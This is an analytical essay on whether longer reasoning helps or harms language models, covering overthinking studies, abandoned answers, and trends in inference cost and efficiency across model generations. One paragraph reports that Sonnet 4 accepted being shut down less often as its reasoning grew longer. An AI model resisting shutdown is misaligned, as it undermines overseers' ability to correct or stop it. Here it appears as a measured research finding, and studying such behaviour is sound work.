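Reports of "overthinking" often merge three findings: accuracy stays flat as the reasoning budget grows, accuracy falls when an evaluator makes the model reason for longer, and a model's longer answers are wrong more often than its shorter ones. Only the second finding is direct evidence that extra reasoning does harm. Longer answers can be wrong more often even where extra reasoning helps, because models write more when a problem is hard.

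*APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that raising the budget from $1 to $50 raised Claude Fable 5's score from 11.8% to 55.2%. At any fixed budget, though, models scored lower on tasks where they used more tokens. Someone who saw results at only one budget might wrongly conclude that models should think less.

### Distractors, misleading clues and logic puzzles

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three open models (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1).

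The simplest task is counting. Each question names two objects, includes as many as five irrelevant statements and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always two. In one example, you have an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and the question is how many fruits you have. Another version uses Python snippets as distractors.

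In a second family of tasks, the model predicts students' grades from habits such as hours of study and sleep. A third consists of 200 zebra puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who has which position, job and so on. The last family has questions related to AI safety that have no correct answers, such as whether the model would mind being shut down.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled setup, they prompted the model with a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, a phrase such as "think harder" and an instruction to use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. In the natural setup, they left the budget out of the prompt, sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and calculated the average accuracy at each rank.

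| Task | Controlled: larger budgets | Natural: longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models got worse; o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved; the rest showed no clear trend | All got worse except o3-mini and o3 |
| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models and Qwen3-32B got worse; OpenAI's models improved; the rest were stable | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; the rest showed small or unclear changes |
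| Grades, no worked examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved; the rest showed no clear trend | Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved; the rest showed no clear trend | All nine got worse |

(The paper is inconsistent about R1 on the zebra puzzles in the controlled setup. One passage describes a pronounced fall and another a flat to noisy trend.)

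Some of the drops were large. With mathematical distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and with Python distractors it fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural setup. The models' written reasoning often included the simple answer as a possibility, then returned to the distractors with attempts to use them.

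OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractors but had trouble with questions that resembled well-known problems. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead of counting the rooms. Adding distractors raised o3's accuracy on such questions, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

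On the grades task, hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades poorly. Giving the models 8 or 16 worked examples removed the effect in almost all of them. The effect was therefore partly due to the original prompt, which gave the models no data showing which factors mattered.

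On the shutdown questions, the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for R1. On most of the other safety questions, no model showed a clear trend.

Gema and colleagues found, however, that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM-IC, whose problems contain irrelevant sentences. The counting failures also depend on the model, since o3 remained nearly perfect on the mathematical version while Opus 4 got worse.

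### Does length cause the errors?

Confusion may make a model both write a long answer and get it wrong, so the length itself may not cause the error. The natural setup can't rule this out. It compares five answers to the same question, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but the model may still get confused in some attempts and not in others.

This alone could produce a very steep fall. Suppose a model gets confused at random in 30% of its attempts, and that confused attempts are always longer and wrong, while the others are always right. The shortest of five answers would then be right 99.8% of the time and the longest only 17% of the time, even though shortening the model's reasoning would not help.

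The objection mostly doesn't apply to the controlled setup. At each requested budget, every question came with the same instruction, and Gema and colleagues averaged all the answers, however long they were. The averages therefore include confused attempts at every budget. If accuracy falls as the requested budget rises, the instruction must have caused the fall.

Opus 4's loss of 10 to 15 points with mathematical distractors is therefore good evidence of harm. R1's 40-point loss is not good evidence, because it appeared only in the natural setup. The zebra puzzle results aren't good evidence either. All nine models' longer answers were worse, but four of the models improved when told to think for longer.

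In the controlled setup, an order to spend thousands of tokens on a trivial question may suggest that the question has a catch, so Gema and colleagues ran a third version in which they told the models they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors, although Opus 4 lost less accuracy than before with Python distractors. The order to keep thinking probably explains only some of the harm.

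*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 11 existing benchmarks by adding irrelevant documents, old chat histories or misleading passages that resembled the question. Again, longer answers were less accurate, which could be due to confusion.

Lee and colleagues' test of agents is more informative. Giving models tools such as a calculator and a document search raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors. They suggest that agents treat whatever their tools return as correct and carry misleading information from one step to the next. The comparison changes both the tools and the amount of compute, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

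The paper appeared in January 2026 but tested models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and an updated DeepSeek-R1. Its results therefore don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still fail in this way.

### Correct answers that models abandon

*When More Thinking Hurts* found that accuracy on 60 AIME problems peaked at 12,000 tokens, and it attributes the later decline to models abandoning correct answers. The study added "Wait" to make models continue and recorded when their answers changed. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-32B had the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had reasoned that it might have overcounted, and it changed the answer to 198.

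The researchers read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In 16, it tried a different approach and went wrong, and in the other 10 its output degraded.

These examples show that models do abandon correct answers, but the paper's count of how often this happens can't be right. It reports that after 12,000 tokens, R1-32B changed 79 answers from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 correct answers. The test has only 60 problems, and the model had about 33 of them right at 12,000 tokens. After that point, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

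The counts also don't match their definition. Each is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so a later starting point should include fewer changes. But the number of correct answers lost rises from 31 when counting from 1,000 tokens to 83 when counting from 16,000. The paper's claim that continuing does more harm than good after about 7,000 tokens is based on these counts.

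The accuracy scores are better evidence, but the drops are small. On GPQA Diamond, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and scored 53.1% with 16,000, which is five fewer correct answers out of 198. To check the forcing method, the study also examined 312 answers that had passed 8,000 tokens without forcing. The longer ones were again less accurate, but this comparison doesn't hold the problems constant, so harder problems or confusion on the model's part could explain the lower accuracy.

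*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found a much larger fall. Repeatedly telling a model to wait and think more raised its accuracy at first. But as its average reasoning length grew from 1,100 tokens to 15,980, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3%, or about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens.

Some of this harm probably comes from the way models are forced to reason longer. Adding "Wait" may make a model less confident in a well-supported answer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that models forced to continue this way eventually become unstable and repeat themselves.

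Accuracy on AIME problems doesn't have to stop improving at 12,000 tokens. Before Zavidnyi and colleagues trained it with a short limit, the newer Qwen3.5-4B kept improving as its token limit rose to 64,000, though it could finish before reaching the limit. It has an eighth as many parameters as R1-32B, so greater size can't explain why it benefited from more tokens.

Models also abandon correct answers without being forced to keep reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found this in both text and image tasks. The errors came more often from drifting logic or a reinterpretation of the image than from arithmetic, which was seldom the cause. Shorter chains of thought didn't reduce the problem.

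The same work reports large gains from stopping each chain at the best moment. These gains are an upper limit because recognising that moment requires knowing the correct answer, just as pass@k is an upper limit when there is no way to choose among the attempts.

A model that abandons some right answers when it reasons longer may correct at least as many wrong ones, so abandoned answers don't prove that extra reasoning lowers overall accuracy.

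### Answers that change when the limit rises

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, measured a similar effect in 56,476 runs of four open models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, with seven output limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Even after they excluded answers cut off by the limit, models answered 3% to 19% of questions correctly at one limit and incorrectly at a higher one, depending on the model and benchmark.

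They interpret this as overthinking, but the experiment's design makes that unlikely. The limit only cuts off the output and gives the model no instruction about how long to think. The models also ran at temperature zero, so they always chose the most likely next token. A model that finishes an answer in 400 tokens under a limit of 512 should therefore write the same 400 tokens under a limit of 4,096. A finished answer can change only if something else differs between the runs.

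Small numerical differences in how a server processes requests are a likely cause. They can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The low overlap between models fits this explanation. If noise affected a random 10% of the questions for each of four models, about 15% of the questions affected in any model would be affected in at least two. Guedes de Souza and Panisson report 6% to 14% and conclude that overthinking is specific to each model, but random noise would produce a similar overlap.

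Running every question several times at the same limit would show whether the limit causes answers to change. If as many answers changed between identical runs as between different limits, the limit would not be the cause.

The study's other main finding, that the ranking of models depends on the token limit, is better supported. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B led with 62.4% at 256 tokens, but gpt-oss-20b led with 94.9% at 4,096. The ranking depends in large part on which models can finish within the limit. Even at the highest limit, Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA questions.

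Accuracy can also rise because the model finishes more of its answers, even if its reasoning is no better. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) raised the output limit for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens on tasks that require processing many items in one prompt. In the main test, overall accuracy rose because far fewer outputs were invalid. Accuracy among valid outputs stayed about the same, although the valid outputs at the two limits could include different items.

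### Easy mathematics, recall and professional work

Accuracy stays flat with more compute when a model needs very little reasoning to reach its best score. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) capped a model's thinking at several lengths and found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was essentially the same with a 256-token cap as with no cap. On the AIME, accuracy never settled, because some chains of thought didn't reach a conclusion.

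The MATH-500 result is surprising because thinking mode added 10 points to Qwen3-8B's score on the same benchmark. One possible explanation is that a model whose thinking phase ends early keeps reasoning in its visible answer, as Qwen3-8B did with thinking switched off. Capping only the thinking tokens would then understate how much reasoning the problems need.

Factual recall and some science exam questions have a different limit, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. It can still help the model recall a fact it partly remembers or rule out wrong options. The limit also depends partly on the test conditions, since a model with a search tool can look up what it doesn't know.

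In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that writing out a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematical and logical tasks and much less with others. But they only prompted models to reason step by step, and their study came before developers widely trained models to reason at length.

Later results have partly reversed that finding. Claude Fable 5's score on *APEX-Accounting* rose at a rate of about 26 points per tenfold increase in budget, close to the slope on the o1 chart. But accounting involves arithmetic, and some of the gain probably came from having enough budget to finish the work. At $1, the model scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks.

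The curve probably becomes less steep at higher budgets. Token use rose only moderately between $10 and $50, and at $50 the models used an average of 65% of what they were allowed. HealthBench is still an example of flat returns outside mathematics, since its scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

### Visual perception

Current models still gain little from extra reasoning when the hard part is seeing an image correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

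The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

The 73% figure depends on how the researchers chose the questions and how many include an image. They started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test over-represents whatever those models found difficult. Still, people can answer these questions easily, so the limit is in the models, not the task.

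A plausible reason is that a model converts an image into numbers before reasoning about it. If the conversion loses a detail, generating more text can't recover it, but looking at the image again might, for example by enlarging part of it.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) provides some evidence that extra compute doesn't reduce every kind of error. It compared models answering directly with the same models working in a loop as agents on 387 visual tasks. Working as agents reduced the number of times they misidentified an object, person or role from 181 to 147, and the number of times they misjudged size, distance or fit from 137 to 105, a drop of about a fifth in each case. But they mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space almost as often as before, 101 times instead of 102.

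The agents' failed runs were also longer than their successful ones. In the Claude Code harness, Opus 5 took a median of 81 steps on the tasks it got wrong and 67 on those it got right. As with the accounting tasks, this is probably because harder tasks take more steps, so it isn't evidence that the extra steps did harm.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Sonnet 5.5 might still have scored lower with fewer calls. Testing this would require limiting the same model to different numbers of calls.

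## How the curves have moved between model generations

When a new model outscores the one before it, its returns curve may have shifted left (the same scores for less compute), reached a higher plateau or become steeper. Scores at a single budget can't show which happened, because any of these changes would raise the new model's score.

The AISI budget sweep is the best evidence on this question because it tested three successive models from each of two developers under the same protocol.

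### Higher plateaus and some steeper slopes

McFadyen and colleagues summarized each model's curve with three numbers: the success rate at the largest budget, the budget at which the success rate first passes 5%, and the average slope from that budget to the plateau (or to the cap, if the curve never flattens). They then checked whether each number changed with the model's release date.

The success rate at the largest budget changed most consistently between older and newer models. Among the 15 possible pairs of six models, the newer model scored higher in 14 on TerminalBench, 14 on FrontierMath and 13 on HLE. If the order were random, the newer model would score higher in 14 or more pairs less than 1% of the time. The correlation between how new a model was and its success rate was nearly perfect for the ten models tested on the short cybersecurity tasks, weaker on SWE-Bench Pro and close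 to zero on HealthBench.

The slope clearly increased only on the cybersecurity tasks. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the newer model had the steeper slope in 12 of 15 pairs, which chance alone would produce about 7% of the time. The other three benchmarks showed little or no trend.

These slopes also depend partly on the height of the plateau. Suppose two curves both pass 5% at 100,000 tokens and flatten at 10 million, one at 45% and the other at 85%. Their slopes are 20 and 40 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the difference comes entirely from the plateaus.

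The evidence for a shift to the left is weaker. On the five main benchmarks, the newer model passed 5% at a smaller budget in 10 or 11 of the 15 pairs, and chance would produce 11 or more about 14% of the time. A model can also pass 5% at a smaller budget without using fewer tokens per solution, if it solves more tasks at every budget.

A broader but cruder comparison in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) also found no consistent trend in slope. Ruiloba Portilla grouped benchmark results by the half-year in which each model came out and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. The curves for later periods were higher and generally peaked at higher token counts. On the AIME, the slopes fell steadily, as one would expect when models approach 100% with few tokens. Each curve combines results from different models, so its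 slope does not reliably show how much any one model gains from thinking longer.

The same analysis suggests one cause of leftward shifts. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about ten times the training compute needed 111,300 inference tokens instead of 1.6 million, or 14 times fewer. (The essay calls this 1.4 tenfold steps, but its figures give 1.2.)

### Reach, reliability and token efficiency

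McFadyen and colleagues also compared the models task by task, because a curve for a whole benchmark can't show whether a newer model solves new tasks, solves the old ones more often or solves them with fewer tokens. They defined reach as the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs, and reliability as the share of its runs on those tasks that succeeded. Token efficiency depends on how many output tokens the model's successful runs took.

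The table shows the changes from the oldest model to the newest, calculated from their regressions for tasks of average difficulty. The models span about a year. "Unclear" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Output tokens per solution | The same, on tasks every model could solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% | −60% |
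| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | unclear (−32%) | too few tasks |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% | −39% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | unclear (+7%) | unclear (−7%) |
| HealthBench | +10 | unclear (+1) | −49% | −37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% | −22% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and token efficiency on four. The last column is a check for bias in the token figures. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so their average token use could rise even if they had become more efficient on every task. Limiting the comparison to tasks that every model could solve didn't reverse any of the four clear savings.

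The two unclear results for token efficiency probably have different explanations. On FrontierMath, the estimated saving is about as large as on TerminalBench, but it is based on only 12 problems, so a real gain could easily go undetected. HLE has 100 questions and both of its estimates are close to zero, which suggests that newer models need about as many tokens per correct answer as older ones.

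Even the clear savings shift a curve less than the gains in reach do. On a logarithmic axis, a 33% saving is less than a fifth of a tenfold step, and a 75% saving is 0.6 of a step. At the slopes AISI measured, these shifts correspond to about 2 points on TerminalBench and 7 points on the cybersecurity tasks. This conversion is rough because the savings cover only output tokens, while the budgets also include everything the model reads.

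All these figures are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Higher reliability also reduces the value of repeated attempts. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting a budget over ten short runs instead of using it on one long run. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A model that already succeeds most of the time gains little from another try, and splitting the budget leaves each run with only a tenth of the tokens. Returns to parallel compute can therefore shrink from one generation to the next while returns to serial compute grow.

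### Equal tokens or each model's best score

The leftward shift matters much more in a comparison from Brown's slides. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 reach nearly the same score when each uses its maximum amount of inference compute, but GPT-5.5 gets there with fewer tokens. At equal numbers of tokens, GPT-5.5 scores much higher.

GPT-5.5 looks like a minor update if you compare only the models' best scores, but it is a big improvement for a user with a limited budget. This is consistent with the modest savings in the AISI study, because the accuracy gained from needing fewer tokens depends on how steeply the curve rises. Halving the tokens needed for a given score adds 3 points at a fixed budget if the curve rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and 9 points if it rises 30.

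A curve can also move both up and to the left. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations of how long users would wait, so they depend on the speed of the service as well as how much work the model does.

Older models can outperform newer ones at small token budgets. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), points to a METR chart of the length of task that agents can complete with different numbers of tokens. With few tokens, o1 does better than its successors o3 and GPT-5, although they can complete longer tasks with more tokens. Reinforcement learning may have taught the later models to reason at length before committing to an answer, which is a handicap when tokens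 are scarce.

The crossing may be partly an artefact of when models submit their answers, though. Some models on METR's charts didn't submit until the last available moment, so they look worse at small budgets than they would if they had been told the limit.

### Faster progress at larger budgets

If newer models gain more from extra compute, progress looks faster when measured with a larger token budget. AISI found this on its cybersecurity tasks. It measured each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

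If the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper has a doubling time of 2.9 months. Over a year, the first trend gives sixfold growth and the second 17-fold, so forecasts for the same models would soon differ widely depending on which trend was extended.

For the best current models, AISI estimates that going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. An evaluator who raised the token budget partway through a series of tests could mistake the effect for a year of improvement in the models.

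The 60% figure is less certain than the general pattern because it comes from a trend through a few leading models. AISI also took the horizons at smaller budgets from longer runs, which can understate what an agent would achieve if it knew it had only 2.5 million tokens. If this affects newer agents more than older ones, the method would make the two trends diverge.

### The cost of a fixed score

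When scores are plotted against dollars spent, a leftward shift in the curve means the same score costs less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a curve rises 20 points per tenfold increase in spending, that decline would add about 22 points a year at a constant budget, as long as the curve stays straight.

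The cost of reaching a given score has fallen at very different rates, depending on the test and the score. According to Epoch AI, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024.

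The choice of method can matter even more. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how fast the cost fell for reaching various scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median decline was 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the more precise estimates was about 32,000-fold, but leaving out a single score level reduced it to 27-fold.

The outlier was the score level for which o1 set the starting cost. As the first reasoning model, o1 was expensive per token and used many tokens. It is an extreme case of a common problem, which is that the first model to reach a score often does so near its own plateau. A slightly better model can then reach the same score without most of the compute, as happened with o3-preview on ARC-AGI. Estimates that start from the first model to reach a score therefore tend to show faster cost declines than estimates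 that start later.

### Fewer tokens or cheaper tokens

The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the price per token, so it can fall even if the model uses just as many tokens. Developers also charge different prices for output, new input and cached input (text the model has already processed, which is discounted). The table separates price from token use in four comparisons between OpenAI models, based on tests by Artificial Analysis. Each multiple is the later model's figure divided by the earlier model's.

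| Models and test | Change in score | Price per token | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index | +6 points | 2.5× | fewer | about 1.6× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Coding Agent Index | +7 points | 2.5× | about 0.33× | about 1.15× |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, Intelligence Index | +4 points | same, but 0.5× for cached input | 1.1× to 1.3× (output only) | 0.69× |
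| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, Intelligence Index | about 0 | 0.2×, and 0.1× for cached input | not given | about 0.15× |

The last row is the clearest example of cost falling at a fixed score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol is on par with GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. But if cached input made up half of GPT-6 Astra's cost, Sol's lower prices would explain the whole saving even if token use hadn't changed. The prices may be lower because Sol is a smaller model that needs less computation per token, or because OpenAI accepted a lower margin, and outsiders can't tell which.

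By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks but cost about 15% more per task. Its curve moved far to the left when plotted against tokens, but its highest-effort result moved slightly to the right when plotted against dollars. At 2.5 times the price per token, using a third of the tokens should have made each task about 17% cheaper. The tokens it saved were therefore probably mostly cached input, which costs little.

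In the third comparison, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol produced more output than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task. The only price that changed was for cached input, which halved. That would explain the whole drop only if cached input had made up about 70% or more of GPT-6 Sol's cost, so the newer model may also have processed less input.

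OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both GPT-6.2 models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Output tokens are only part of an agent's compute, though.

(Scores on the index also can't be compared across versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September 2026 and about 57 in November, presumably because Artificial Analysis revised the index in October.)

### How much of the progress is higher spending?

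Even if each model's curve is better than the previous model's, developers and evaluators may also be using more inference compute with each generation. Some of the rise in the best scores would then come from this increase in compute, which can't continue indefinitely.

Ord argues that this is happening to METR's time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. He used a METR chart of time horizon against cost to calculate each agent's hourly cost, dividing the cost of reaching a given horizon by the time a person would need for a task of that length. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour.

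At the cheapest points on their curves, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Hourly costs were much higher near the plateaus. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour at a 45-minute horizon to $120 at two hours, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that growing inference compute is driving part of METR's trend.

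He also warns that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from o1's, which may have made the estimates several times too high. Because the OpenAI models have the highest hourly costs, a correction could weaken the trend considerably.

Ord's method probably overstates hourly costs as well. METR estimates an agent's horizon from its results on tasks of all lengths, so successes on tasks longer than the horizon help raise it. Suppose an agent needs a spending limit of $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon, because its successes on four-hour tasks cost $20 each. Ord would divide $20 by two hours and get $10 an hour, although the agent completed the four-hour tasks at $5 an hour.

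Ryan Greenblatt made a different objection in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Longer tasks take more work for people as well as for AI, so a rising cost per task doesn't show that AI labour is becoming less economical. If one model does a one-hour task for $10 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $80, the cost per task rises eightfold, but both models cost about 8% as much as a person paid $120 an hour. Greenblatt would attribute a gain to inference scaling only if that percentage rises.

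He expects each model's cost to grow roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further gains become much more expensive. Better models would extend the proportional part to longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with the olympiad gold medals in mathematics as a likely exception. His charts illustrate the hypothesis with invented data, so they aren't evidence for it.

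Ord and Greenblatt disagree less about the right measure than they may seem to. If C is the cost of a task and h is the time a person would need for it, Ord's hourly cost is C/h. Greenblatt's measure is C/(w·h), where w is the human wage. At a constant wage, the two rise and fall together. Both rise only if the cost of tasks at the limit of a model's ability grows faster than the length of those tasks, so their remaining dispute is over whether that happens.

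AISI's results give Greenblatt some support. The cybersecurity horizon kept doubling with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so the number of tokens per hour of human work fell as the tasks got longer. AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens needed to solve a task grows no faster than the time a person needs. But the same number of tokens may cost more on newer models, and cybersecurity may differ from METR's software tasks.

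To settle the question, an evaluator would need the actual cost of every run, including failures, and the human time for every task, across several generations of models. The evaluator would also have to tell the agents their budgets, because otherwise a low-budget result would be only the first part of an expensive run. The evaluator could then estimate each model's horizon with unlimited spending and again with spending capped at, say, a tenth of the human cost.

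If the horizon grew equally fast with and without the cap, higher relative spending would explain none of the trend. If the horizon doubled every four months without the cap and every six months with it, higher relative spending would account for about a third of the growth rate.
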